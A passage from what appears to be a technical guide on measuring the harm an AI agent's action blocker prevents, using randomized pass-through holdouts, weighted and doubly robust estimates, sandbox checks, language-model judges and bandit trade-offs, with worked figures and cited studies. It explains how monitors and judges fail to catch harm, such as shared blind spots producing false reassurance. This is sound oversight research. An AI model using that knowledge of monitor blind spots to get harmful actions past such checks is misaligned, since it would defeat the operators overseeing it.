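The 2011 paper compared three ways of estimating a classifier's error rate on the nine public data sets mentioned earlier: weighting, a simple linear model, and the two combined. The model alone beat weighting on the two smallest data sets, but its typical error was roughly 2 to 14 times larger than weighting's on the other seven. The combined estimate was better than weighting on seven data sets, tied on one and was very slightly worse on another. The largest proportional gain was on "letter", a data set with 26 classes, where the typical error fell from 0.049 to 0.030.

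In a second test, the researchers estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from a biased sample of its users. Adding a linear model reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average. The outcomes in these tests were far more common than harm among flagged actions, and rare outcomes are harder to predict accurately enough to reduce the error much.

### How accurate the predictions have to be

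A risk score might place half of the 2,000 harmful actions in the top 1% of flagged actions. For most purposes this would be a good score, since an action in the top 1% would be about 100 times as likely to be harmful as one below it. But the top 1% contains 10,000 actions, of which only 1,000 would be harmful, so the best prediction for each would be 0.1.

A harmful action in this group has a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81, instead of 1. The 9,000 harmless actions in the group each add 0.01, and the 1,000 harmful actions outside it each still add almost 1. The squared errors add up to about 1,899, compared with 2,000 without a model. The standard error is the square root of 1,899 × 99, or about 434, only slightly lower than the 445 without a model.

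A check that first runs each command in a sandbox might find 80% of the harmful actions (its *recall*) and be right about 90% of the actions it marks (its *precision*). It would then mark 1,778 actions, 1,600 of them harmful, and the best prediction for each marked action would be 0.9. The squared errors would add up to about 560, mostly from the 400 harmful actions the check misses, and the standard error would fall to 235.

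Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, prove a simple rule for such cases. When the outcome is rare and the model gives a yes-or-no prediction, the share of the variance that remains is about

1 − recall × precision

The table applies the rule to these two predictors and two others.

| Predictor | Recall | Precision | Variance removed | Standard error |
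|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0% | 445 |
| Risk score with half the harms in its top 1% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 434 |
| Judge that catches 80% of harms and wrongly marks 1% of harmless actions | 80% | 14% | 11% | 420 |
| Risk score with all the harms in its top 1% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 398 |
| Sandbox check | 80% | 90% | 72% | 235 |

The score that puts every harm in its top 1% would have an AUROC of about 0.996, close to perfect, even if it ordered the actions within that 1% at random. It would still leave 80% of the variance, because four out of five actions in the top group are harmless. To remove most of the variance, the model therefore has to predict almost exactly which actions cause harm, rather than only rank them by risk.

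The same rule applies to a model that gives probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that one in ten actions given a probability of 10% does harm, the share of variance removed roughly equals the average probability the model gives to harmful actions. To halve the standard error, that average has to be 75%.

An operator can use the extra precision to let fewer harms through. With the sandbox check, the company could cut *e* from 1% to about 0.28% and keep the original standard error of 445, letting through 5 or 6 harms a quarter instead of 20. With the risk score that has half the harms in its top 1%, the company could prevent only one more harm a quarter at the same standard error.

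#### The limit set by the available information

A more sophisticated model can't always make the estimate more precise. One term in the variance formula from Dudík and colleagues comes from differences in outcome between cases with the same model inputs. This term remains even if the model predicts the exact chance of harm in each case.

Iyanda and Arief measured this limit in a simulated power grid, where a model used temperature, forecast demand and storm warnings to predict outages. The best possible predictions from those three inputs would have removed 63% to 65% of the variance. Boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, removed 60% to 64%, so a better algorithm could have added almost nothing. Halving the random variation that the inputs didn't capture raised the limit from 64% to 79%, and doubling it lowered the limit to 38%.

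For a blocker, this suggests collecting better information before building a better model. If a judge's only input is a deletion command, its prediction can't account for whether the folder has a backup. Recording the folder's contents, its last backup and whether the credentials give access to production could improve the predictions more than using a larger judge would.

### Prediction-powered inference and audited judges

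Machine-learning researchers often call this correction *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine a small set of labeled cases with predictions for a much larger set in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their estimate is the average prediction plus the average error on the labeled cases, and its confidence intervals require no assumptions about the algorithm that made the predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that this is a special case of the doubly robust estimate. In a holdout with a single *e*, the passed actions are the labeled cases.

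The basic version treats the labeled cases as a simple random sample, so it needs weights when *e* varies. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* provides them for companies that compare customer service systems. A language model scores every conversation, and human experts audit some of them, with a known probability that may depend on the score. The estimate for each system is

average score + average of *A* × (expert's rating − score) / π

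where *A* is 1 if an expert audited the conversation and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of an audit. If π is replaced with *e*, this is the blocker's doubly robust estimate divided by the number of flagged actions.

The paper proves that both obvious shortcuts can fail. If the judge is biased toward one system, collecting more of its scores can't reliably show which system is best. If experts mostly audit conversations that look doubtful, the plain average of their ratings can remain wrong however many they audit. The weighted correction avoids both problems. In a test on support tickets, the method chose the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%. An audit there takes only an expert's time, whereas for a blocker it requires the operator to let a possibly dangerous action run.

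*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges at once and provides confidence sequences for the result. The guarantee depends on random audits with known probabilities. It holds even if the judges are biased, badly calibrated or prone to the same mistakes, and these flaws affect only how many audits are needed. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

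#### Scaling the predictions

The calculations for the two risk scores assumed that the operator turned each score into a realistic probability. Using a yes-or-no prediction instead can make the estimate worse than using no model. If the company treats every action in the top 1% of the weaker score as harmful, the predictions contain 9,000 false alarms and 1,000 missed harms. The standard error rises to 995, more than twice what it is without a model. The sandbox check is accurate enough that using its result directly raises the standard error only from 235 to 239.

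*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying every prediction by a number λ, chosen from the labeled data. A λ of 0 leaves the predictions out, and a λ of 1 uses them unchanged. The best λ for the weaker risk score is about 0.1, which brings the standard error back to 434.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with the best λ and a large set of predictions, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. It also shows that, for a given set of yes-or-no predictions, no other method that is unbiased in large samples can do better. Before the holdout begins, an operator can calculate *R*² from the harm rate and the model's recall and false-alarm rate. *R*² is 5% for the weaker risk score and 72% for the sandbox check, matching the table.

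*PPI++* says that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this is true only with enough labels, because tuning λ on a small sample adds error. For normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. With 20 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.24.

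Harm data are far from normally distributed, and the number of harms in the holdout matters more than the number of passed actions. Iyanda and Arief found that with about two observed outages, tuning could increase the variance and made the intervals too narrow. From about 20 outages onward, the intervals were close to their stated accuracy. The running example has 20 harms, so it is only just large enough. A company that expects two or three harms should fix its scaling in advance, using earlier quarters or sandbox results.

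### Where the predictions can come from

**Rules** are the simplest source of predictions. A rule might predict harm when a command drops a production table that has no recent backup. The most useful rules identify actions that are almost certain to do harm. Rules that identify harmless actions help less, because a harmless action already adds nothing to the variance when its prediction is zero.

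A language-model judge can read the command, the user's instructions and any recorded facts about the target, then estimate the chance of harm. The operator has to ask the judge about the outcome rather than whether the action was authorized, because an unauthorized deletion may do no damage. The blocker's own yes-or-no verdict doesn't help, because it is the same for every flagged action, but its numerical score may be useful.

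**A sandbox run** can come much closer to determining the outcome because it runs the command on a copy of the environment. If the sandbox is unrealistic, it removes less of the variance, but the doubly robust estimate stays unbiased because the live holdout corrects the sandbox's errors.

If sandbox runs are too expensive for a million actions, the company can test a sample. Suppose it tests the 10,000 passed actions and a random 100,000 of the blocked ones, then scales up the predictions to represent all flagged actions. The standard error rises only from 235 to about 260. The passed actions should go through the sandbox before they run, from the same kind of snapshot as the blocked ones. Otherwise the sandbox predictions may be more accurate for passed actions, and the correction will not apply to the blocked ones.

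A model that learns from examples also needs examples of harm. When Iyanda and Arief trained boosted trees on 10,000 ordinary simulated days, the trees removed 34% of the variance for outages with a 1 in 1,000 chance, 5% at 1 in 10,000 and none for rarer ones, because the training data contained no extreme days. When they trained the trees on the same number of days but deliberately overrepresented hot days and high demand forecasts, the trees removed at least 60% at every level down to 1 in a million.

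An operator can train the predictor on past incidents, harmful commands planted in test environments, and sandbox results. The estimate is unbiased even if this training data doesn't resemble live traffic, as long as it is separate from the holdout.

### Mistakes that remove the guarantee

#### Training on the harms being counted

Suppose the company trains a flexible model on the quarter's holdout and the model memorizes the 20 harmful actions. It predicts 1 for those 20 and 0 for everything else. The predictions add up to 20, and the model makes no errors on the passed actions, so the correction is zero. The estimate is 20 harms instead of 2,000, with a reported standard error of zero.

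Most models memorize less completely, but any overfitting has a similar effect. The model is more accurate on the passed actions than on the blocked ones, so the correction is too small. Choosing λ from the same harms causes a milder version of the problem. Mani and colleagues show that it biases the estimate and makes the usual intervals too narrow.

If there isn't enough separate data, the remedy is *cross-fitting*:

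1. Divide all the flagged actions at random into two halves, keeping each session within one half.
2. Train the model on the passed actions in one half, and use it to calculate the doubly robust total for the other.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Add the two totals.

No action then influences its own prediction. Zrnic and Candès (2023) found in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that a related method gives consistently more precise results than setting aside part of the labeled data only for training. But with 20 harms in the holdout, each model would learn from about 10, which is too few for anything but a very simple model. Cross-fitting is more useful for scaling the output of a judge or sandbox that already works.

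#### Using one judge for both the prediction and the label

The correction compares predictions with what happened. If the same language model predicts the harm and later judges whether it occurred, the comparison may only measure the model's consistency rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

Suppose half of the 2,000 harmful actions leak passwords, and the judge recognizes every kind of harm except these leaks. It predicts 1,000 harms. About 20 harmful actions run, and when the judge reviews them, it misses the leaks again. Its labels match its predictions exactly, so the company reports 1,000 harms with a standard error of zero. A reviewer who could recognize leaks would have found about 10 missed harms, each representing 100, and corrected the estimate to about 2,000.

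A label that misses half the harm would also halve the ordinary weighted estimate. The shared judge is worse because its mistakes make the model look excellent.

Using a different language model for the labels may not help much, because judges that miss the same problems will give the same false reassurance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five automated judges on seven sets of graded answers. In at least five of the seven, every pair of judges agreed with each other more closely than any judge agreed with the reference labels.

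The labels should therefore come from evidence that the predictor didn't have, such as the before-and-after snapshots suggested earlier, a server's access records or a person's investigation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems built on language-model judges either treat the verdicts as the truth or correct them informally. An operator who adopts a standard tool should therefore check how it handles the verdicts.

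Another approach is to measure a judge's error rates on a small labeled set and allow for them in the analysis, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does to test language models. This works poorly for counting rare harms. For example, one judge in the table wrongly marks 1% of harmless actions. Measuring that rate on the 9,980 harmless actions in the holdout is accurate only to within about 0.1 percentage points, or about 1,000 of the million flagged actions. Subtracting the expected false alarms and dividing by the judge's net detection rate would give a standard error of nearly 1,300, almost three times the standard error of weighting without a judge.

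### Relying on the model where the weights are large

Even a good model makes some errors, and large weights magnify them. In the mixed design from the earlier sections, half of the flagged actions have an *e* of 10% and half have an *e* of 0.1%, with 1,000 harmful actions in each half. The ordinary weighted estimate has a standard error of 1,004. The sandbox check reduces it to about 530, and nearly all of that comes from the half with an *e* of 0.1%, where each weight is 1,000.

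Wang and colleagues propose the SWITCH estimator for this situation. Their minimax bound shows that some assumption about outcomes is unavoidable. SWITCH uses weighting, or the doubly robust estimate, for actions with weights below a threshold. Above the threshold, it uses the model's predictions without correction.

With a threshold of 100, the company would use the doubly robust estimate for the half with an *e* of 10% and count the actions the sandbox check marks in the other half. The check marks 889 actions there, so the total is 111 too low on average. The typical error, including both this bias and chance variation, is about 120, less than a quarter of the doubly robust estimate's.

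The improvement depends on the check being as accurate in that half as the company believes. If it recognized only 20% of the harmful actions there, with the same number of false alarms, it would mark 289 actions and the total would be 711 too low. The company would be unlikely to notice the problem from the holdout, because only about 500 actions from that half run and, on average, one of them does harm.

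Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that minimizes the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. On ten public data sets, the version of SWITCH that includes the doubly robust estimate did better overall than weighting, a model alone or the doubly robust estimate alone. Its advantage grew when the researchers added noise to the outcomes.

However, the automatic rule is too cautious to be useful for rare harm, because it assumes that the model could be completely wrong about every action above the threshold. With 500,000 such actions, the largest possible bias is 500,000 harms, so the rule would always select weighting over the model.

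The company therefore has to set the threshold by judgment, before it sees the results. It should also report the two parts separately, as about 1,000 harms estimated from the holdout and 889 predicted by the sandbox check. The confidence interval should cover only the holdout estimate, because chance variation doesn't show how wrong the uncorrected predictions might be.

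## Choose which flagged actions to let through, and how often

In the running example, every flagged action has the same 1% chance of running. A company could instead let some kinds of flagged action through more often than others, or change the probabilities as results come in. The best choice depends on whether the company wants to improve its blocker or measure the harm the current one prevents, and on how it weighs the harm it lets through.

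### The blocker as a bandit problem

Machine-learning researchers would describe the blocker's task as a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler who plays one slot machine sees what it pays but not what the others would have paid. In a contextual bandit, the learner also gets some information about each case, called the context, before choosing. For a flagged action, the context is the command, its target and the user's instructions, and the choice is whether to allow or block the action. Allowing it reveals the harm it causes, while blocking it reveals only what the agent does next.

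Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the total it loses by not always making the best choice. If blocking is right for nearly all flagged actions, the regret from letting some through at random is roughly the harm those actions cause, minus the value of the harmless work they do.

Theorists call this one-sided version of the problem *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to Helmbold and colleagues, who in 1992 imagined someone in a packing plant learning to spot bad apples by sight. The only way to find out whether an apple is bad is to taste it, so the learner never discovers which untasted apples they misjudged. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes one of Helmbold's algorithms, which tastes a random selection of the apples that the learner has judged not worth tasting. A pass-through holdout similarly lets through a random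 selection of the actions that the blocker has flagged.

A learner doesn't strictly need the randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules that can be learned under the easiest standard conditions, with every label visible, can also be learned from tasted apples alone by a learner that makes no random choices. Measuring harm by weighting does need randomness, because an action that a deterministic rule always blocks has an *e* of zero, and no weight can make up for that.

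Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds the best policy for a simple version of the selective labels problem, in which all cases look alike and the decision-maker can learn their success rate only by accepting some. If future results count for less than present ones, the best policy accepts cases until the record looks bad enough, then rejects all the rest. It is more lenient early on, when the decision-maker learns more from each acceptance. If only the long-run average matters, the best policies always accept with some positive probability, because a finite number of bad outcomes doesn't change an average over infinitely many cases.

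An operator can't ignore harm just because it is finite, so the policy that eventually stops is more realistic. A blocker that followed it would soon stop allowing a dangerous kind of command. That may be good for customers, but from then on the log would contain no data for estimating the harm prevented.

*Epsilon-greedy* is a simple algorithm that never stops exploring. It picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best. When the two options are to allow or block a flagged action, a random pick allows it half the time, so an ε of 2% gives every flagged action an *e* of 1%. The holdout in the running example is therefore a form of epsilon-greedy.

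### Why learning and measuring call for different probabilities

Suppose that needlessly blocking a harmless action does 1/500 as much damage as a harmful action. The company should then allow any kind of action whose harm rate is below about 0.2%. To improve its blocker, it needs to know which kinds are below that rate, so it learns most from letting through actions of kinds whose harm rates are close to 0.2%. If it is already fairly sure that 5% of deletions of a certain kind would do harm, letting more of them through is very unlikely to change the decision to block them.

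But those deletions may account for much of the harm the blocker prevents. A company that rarely lets them run can't measure that harm well, even if it learns a lot about borderline cases.

In the mixed design from earlier sections, half of the would-be harm has an *e* of 10% and half has an *e* of 0.1%. The company lets about 101 harms through and gets a standard error of 1,004. If it set *e* to 5.05% for everything, it would let the same number of harms through but get a standard error of 194.

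Many bandit algorithms make this worse over time. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a learner as successful if its average regret per decision shrinks toward zero, which for a blocker means letting through a shrinking share of harmful actions. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) explains that accurate estimates require the probability of choosing each option to stay above zero, but the algorithms with the lowest regret let the probability of choosing an inferior option approach zero.

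### How to divide the holdout between risk groups

Suppose the blocker's score splits the million flagged actions into two groups. The high-risk group has 100,000 actions and the low-risk group has 900,000. Each group contains 1,000 would-be harms, so the harm rates are 1% and about 0.11%.

For a group with *N* flagged actions and *H* would-be harms, the formula from the weighting section gives a variance of *H*(1 − *e*)/*e*, or *H*/*e* − *H*. A small increase in *e* reduces this variance at a rate of *H*/*e*². The important quantity is the variance the company removes per unit of whatever resource is scarce.

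#### When checking is the limit

If investigators can check only 10,000 passed actions a quarter, passes are scarce. Raising *e* adds passes at a rate of *N*, so each extra pass removes *H*/(*N* × *e*²) of variance. If this figure were higher in one group than in the other, the company could reduce its error by moving passes to that group. At the best split the two are equal, which means that *e* is proportional to

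√(*H*/*N*)

or the square root of the group's harm rate. The high-risk group has nine times the harm rate, so its *e* should be three times as high, at 2.5% compared with 0.83%.

This is nearly the same as *Neyman allocation*, a rule from 1934 that survey statisticians still use. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) describes it as sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is almost exactly the square root of the rate.

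#### When harm is the limit

For most blockers, the main constraint is how much harm they let through. Raising *e* adds expected harms at a rate of *H* and reduces variance at a rate of *H*/*e*², so each extra expected harm reduces variance by 1/*e*². This reduction depends only on *e*, so the best design uses the same *e* for both groups.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | *e*, high-risk group | *e*, low-risk group | Actions passed | Harms let through | Standard error |
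|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same *e* for both groups | 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 445 |
| Square-root rule | 2.5% | 0.83% | 10,000 | 33 | 397 |
| Same *e*, with as many harms as the square-root rule | 1.67% | 1.67% | 16,667 | 33 | 344 |
| *e* falls in proportion to risk | 0.2% | 1.8% | 16,400 | 20 | 744 |

The square-root rule reduces the standard error by 11% without increasing the number of passes, but it lets through two-thirds more harm. A company willing to accept that much harm would do better to raise *e* equally for all flagged actions, if it can check the extra passes.

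The last row is a poor choice for counting harms, even though it looks cautious. The company lets through the same 20 harms as in the first row, but the standard error is 744 instead of 445. About 18 of those harms come from the low-risk group and count 56 times each, while only about 2 come from the high-risk group and count 500 times each. In roughly one of every seven quarters, none come from the high-risk group, and the estimate misses half the harm. Stripe has used a pass-through function that falls with risk, which the next section covers.

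No other division, with any number of groups, gives a smaller standard error than the first row. If the company lets through an average of *B* of the *H* harms, the variance of the weighted estimate is at least *H*²/*B* − *H*. With *B* = 20 and *H* = 2,000, the smallest possible standard error is 445, which matches the first row.

The company also doesn't need to know the harm rates to use a uniform *e*, as it would for the square-root rule. A pilot of 1,000 passes would typically include only two harms, too few to tell the groups' rates apart. For ordinary experiments, Lin and colleagues found that a modest pilot followed by an adjusted allocation can beat equal sampling when the groups differ enough in variability. With rare harms, the pilot would have to be much larger, so past incidents or sandbox runs may be a better guide to the relative rates.

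#### When both matter

In practice, checking costs something and so does harm. If checking a passed action costs *c* and each harm costs *h*, the best *e* for a group with harm rate *p* is proportional to

√(*p* / (*c* + *h* × *p*))

When the harm rate is low, most of the cost comes from checking, and *e* rises with the square root of *p*. As the rate increases, harm comes to account for most of the cost, and *e* levels off. If a check costs $10 and a harm costs $10,000, the high-risk group's *e* should be about 1.3 times the low-risk group's, compared with three times under the square-root rule.

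#### When there is an outcome model

A good outcome model justifies letting through fewer of the most dangerous actions. The variance of a doubly robust estimate depends on the model's prediction errors, so for a fixed number of harms let through, the best *e* for a group is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the group's total squared error to its number of would-be harms.

With the sandbox check from the last section, the squared errors add up to about 160 for the marked actions, 1,600 of which are harmful, and to about 400 for the unmarked actions, 400 of which are harmful. The marked actions therefore have a tenth as much squared error per harmful action, and their *e* should be about a third of the *e* for unmarked actions.

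With 20 harms let through, the best probabilities are about 0.7% for marked actions and 2.2% for unmarked ones. The standard error falls from 235 to about 201. This requires more checking, because about 22,000 actions would run instead of 10,000.

### How severity changes the answer

When flagged actions differ in how much loss they could cause, the best probabilities of letting them through depend on what the company is estimating and how much worse it considers a large loss than a small one.

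Take an action that would cost *L* dollars, and let *P* be the price the company puts on that loss. *P* might equal *L*, or it might be much more if a large loss could bankrupt the company. For an estimate of total dollar losses, the action adds about *L*²/*e* to the variance and *P* × *e* to the expected price of the holdout. By the same reasoning as before, the best *e* is proportional to

*L* / √*P*

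If the estimate is a count of harms, each harmful action adds 1/*e* to the variance regardless of the size of the loss, so the best *e* is proportional to 1/√*P*. The table shows both rules applied to a $100,000 loss and a $1,000 loss.

| How much worse the company considers the larger loss | Best *e* for the larger loss, when estimating dollars | Best *e* for the larger loss, when counting harms |
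|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times the *e* for the smaller loss | 1/10 |
| 10,000 times | The same | 1/100 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |

In the first row, the company prices each loss at its dollar amount, as a large firm that insures itself might. To estimate the dollar losses prevented, it should let through a larger share of severe actions than of mild ones, because severe actions contribute most of the uncertainty. Few operators would be comfortable doing that, which suggests that they price large losses more steeply than they might say. If the price rises faster than the square of the loss, the company should instead let through a smaller share of severe actions.

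The operator doesn't know each action's loss beforehand, so it has to apply these rules to groups, such as commands that touch production databases. Even a perfect grouping may not help much. In the sizing section's example, 1,990 harms cost $1,000 each and 10 cost $1,000,000 each. Suppose the company could tell which actions were severe and counted every dollar of loss equally. It could let through 1.2% of the severe actions and 0.04% of the others without increasing its expected losses. The standard error would fall only from about $31 million to $29 million, and the company would usually see one harm or none.

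For some actions, no price is acceptable, and *e* has to be zero, which leaves their harm out of the estimate.

### Auditing taxpayers while estimating the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar conflict between acting and measuring. It wants to audit the people who owe the most, but it also has to estimate the tax gap, which is roughly the total it would recover by auditing everyone. It has run about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate the gap, and a separate program of targeted audits to collect tax.

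Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, all with known results, and had each method select 600 a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Each method received the results a year late, as the IRS usually would, and the researchers repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

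Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much each taxpayer owes and sorts the returns into bins by predicted amount. To choose each return to audit, it draws a bin at random, favoring bins with high predictions, and then picks a random return from that bin. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the method can use inverse propensity weighting. A setting controls how strongly the draw favors high predictions, and a minimum probability for each bin keeps the weights from becoming too large.

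The researchers compared it with a greedy method that always audits the highest predictions, with epsilon-greedy, and with *optimism*, which adds a bonus to uncertain predictions. The last column below combines bias and spread into one typical error.

| Method | Revenue | Source of the estimate | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best revenue | $41.5 million | Weighting | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
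| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | Weighting | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | Random audits only | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | Model | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Optimism | $42.4 million | Model | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | Model | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | Random audits | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |

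Adaptive Bin Sampling collected over three times as much as random audits, and its estimate was less noisy than the one from epsilon-greedy's random audits alone. The 4.3% bias in the latter estimate is probably due to chance, because a properly weighted random sample is unbiased in theory.

Henderson and colleagues consider the model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. Still, epsilon-greedy with a model had the smallest typical error in the table, even smaller than entirely random audits. But the researchers could measure this method's bias only because they knew the result of every case. An operator blocking live actions would see a stable estimate and could not tell whether it was off by 6% or 60%. A doubly robust estimate would use the holdout to correct the bias.

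The optimistic method also selected more high-income taxpayers for audit than the greedy method did, without collecting more revenue. This was apparently because the model's errors were larger for high incomes and the optimistic method ranks uncertain cases higher. An optimistic blocker would tend to let through the flagged actions with the most uncertain predictions, which could include the most destructive ones.

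Audits and blockers also have different incentives. The IRS gains by auditing the riskiest returns, and those audits also sample the most variable cases. A blocker's operator, however, is harmed by every harmful action it lets through. An audit that finds nothing burdens an honest taxpayer, whereas letting a harmless action through helps the user. Adaptive Bin Sampling's focus on high-risk cases is therefore a poor model for a blocker, but its known probabilities and its minimum for every bin are worth copying.

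### Collecting data within a safety limit

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action probabilities that minimize the variance of the estimate, subject to a cap on expected harm. The cap is a multiple of the harm expected from running the policy they want to evaluate.

In a simulated grid world, the paper's method had a cost per run about 15% lower than running the policy itself, while an earlier method that minimized variance and ignored safety had a cost about 60% higher. In five robot simulations, the paper's method reached a given accuracy at 25% to 58% less total cost than running the policy.

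A relative cap is far too loose for a blocker. The policy being evaluated is "let every flagged action run," which would cause 2,000 harms in the running example, so a cap at that level would allow the company to switch off its blocker. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed cap is also possible but can make some problems impossible to solve. A fixed cap that covers only the harm from passed actions avoids this, because a small enough *e* always satisfies it.

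The cap should apply to the holdout as a whole, although Chen and colleagues apply theirs separately in each situation. If a company capped the expected harm from each flagged action, an action with nine times the risk could have only one-ninth the *e*. The last row of the risk-group table shows this design, which has a standard error of 744. A cap of 20 harms on the total would allow a uniform *e*, with a standard error of 445.

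*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) keeps a running safety budget. The method starts from a default policy known to be safe and requires that total performance never fall more than a set fraction below what the default would have achieved. It collects informative data while there is budget left, then returns to the default until the budget recovers. The paper also proves that in some problems no method can collect data efficiently and stay within the limit, even when the variability of the outcomes is known.

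By default, a blocker stops everything it flags, so *e* would drop to zero if the budget ran out. The estimate would leave out actions flagged while *e* is zero. If the company can tolerate it, lowering *e* to a small positive value is better for measurement, though each harm seen while *e* is low will have a large weight.

### The trade-off between regret and estimation error

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to give precise estimates with very little harm. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, show that there is a limit. They study experiments that try to earn as much as possible and also estimate how much better one option is than another. Simchi-Levi and Wang prove in the paper's online appendix that for any algorithm and any estimator, there is some problem in which

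estimation error × √regret

is at least a fixed constant. Regret here is the total over the experiment. Cutting it to a quarter therefore at least doubles the smallest error that any method can guarantee.

The weighted estimate follows the same pattern. By the sizing rule, its relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of harms let through, whatever the traffic.

The theorem concerns the worst case and ignores constant factors, so it leaves room for improvement on particular problems. With the sandbox check and a uniform *e*, the product falls from about 1 to about 0.5. But the theorem rules out an algorithm that keeps improving its estimates on every problem while the total harm stays fixed.

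Simchi-Levi and Wang also designed an algorithm that can reach any point along this limit. After it identifies the worse option, it still chooses that option with a probability proportional to 1/*t*^α, where *t* is the number of decisions so far and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 keeps the probability constant, which makes the error shrink as fast as possible but makes regret grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Regret grows very slowly when α is 1, but the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink. In their simulations, a standard algorithm built only to minimize regret had the lowest regret but no guarantee on its estimates.

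Shrinking *e* over time has no advantage if the only goal is to measure harm. If *e* fell as 1/√*t* over the million flagged actions in the running example, with harm spread evenly through the quarter, about 4 harms would get through and the standard error would be about 1,150. A constant *e* of 0.2% would let through the same number of harms, with a smaller standard error of 1,000.

Zhang and Wang mention later work suggesting that an algorithm can have both low regret and low error if the cases are diverse enough. Diversity helps when the best choice differs from case to case, because the algorithm then tries every option during normal operation. A blocker gets little of this benefit because it blocks every flagged action by default.

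*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies algorithms that choose several things at once. The estimates were better when the algorithms received a separate outcome for each choice than when they received only the total, and regret was of the same order. If a blocker randomizes whole sessions, this is a reason to trace each harm to the action that caused it instead of recording one total for the session.

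A company can also put error and harm on a single scale. Lin and colleagues do this for general experiments, and their combined loss shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of cases. Suppose a company with a blocker minimizes the sum of its relative standard error and a penalty proportional to *e*, the share of protection it gives up. If the best *e* in the running example is 1%, a company with eight times the traffic and the same penalty should set *e* to 0.5%. It would let through 80 harms instead of 20, and its relative standard error would fall from 22% to 11%. If the penalty were proportional to the number of harms instead of the share, the larger company would have no reason to let through more than 20.

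### When the probabilities respond to results

A company will want to lower *e* if the holdout turns out worse than expected. Suppose it sets *e* to 1% for the first half of the quarter. If more than 10 harms get through, it cuts *e* to 0.2% for the second half; otherwise it leaves *e* at 1%. If each half contains 1,000 would-be harms, the company will cut *e* in about 42% of quarters.

The plain harm rate among passed actions is now biased. Scaled up to a million flagged actions, it averages about 2,080 harms instead of 2,000. The company collects as much data as before after a lucky first half but less after an unlucky one, so there is less data to correct the bad luck and the early harms count for too much.

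Weighting each harm by the value of *e* in effect when the action ran removes this bias, because each action's average contribution is still the harm it would do if let through, whatever happened earlier. The company can therefore use past results to set *e* as it likes, as long as it fixes each value before the draw and keeps it above zero.

The error is harder to handle, because the second half's estimate has a standard error of 315 if the company left *e* alone and 706 if it cut *e*. Over many quarters, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. This mixture isn't normal, so confidence intervals that assume a normal distribution can miss the true value more often than they should. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two identical options. Each gets half of the cases at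 first, and then whichever looks better gets 90%. The weighted estimates are unbiased, but they aren't normally distributed even with a million cases.

#### Adaptive weighting

Hadad and colleagues address this by giving each observation a second weight, so that every period adds a predictable amount to the variance. In the simplest version, this weight is proportional to √*e*. The operator multiplies each observation's estimate by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

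If the company cuts *e* from 1% to 0.2%, the second half's weight is √0.2, or about 0.45, relative to 1 for the first half, so the first half gets about 69% of the total weight and the second about 31%. The standard error for the quarter is about 616, compared with 773 if both halves count equally. More importantly, the estimate divided by its standard error is approximately normal in large samples. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, intervals built this way had roughly the right coverage. A more elaborate version, which further reduces the weights of unlikely observations, gave narrower intervals.

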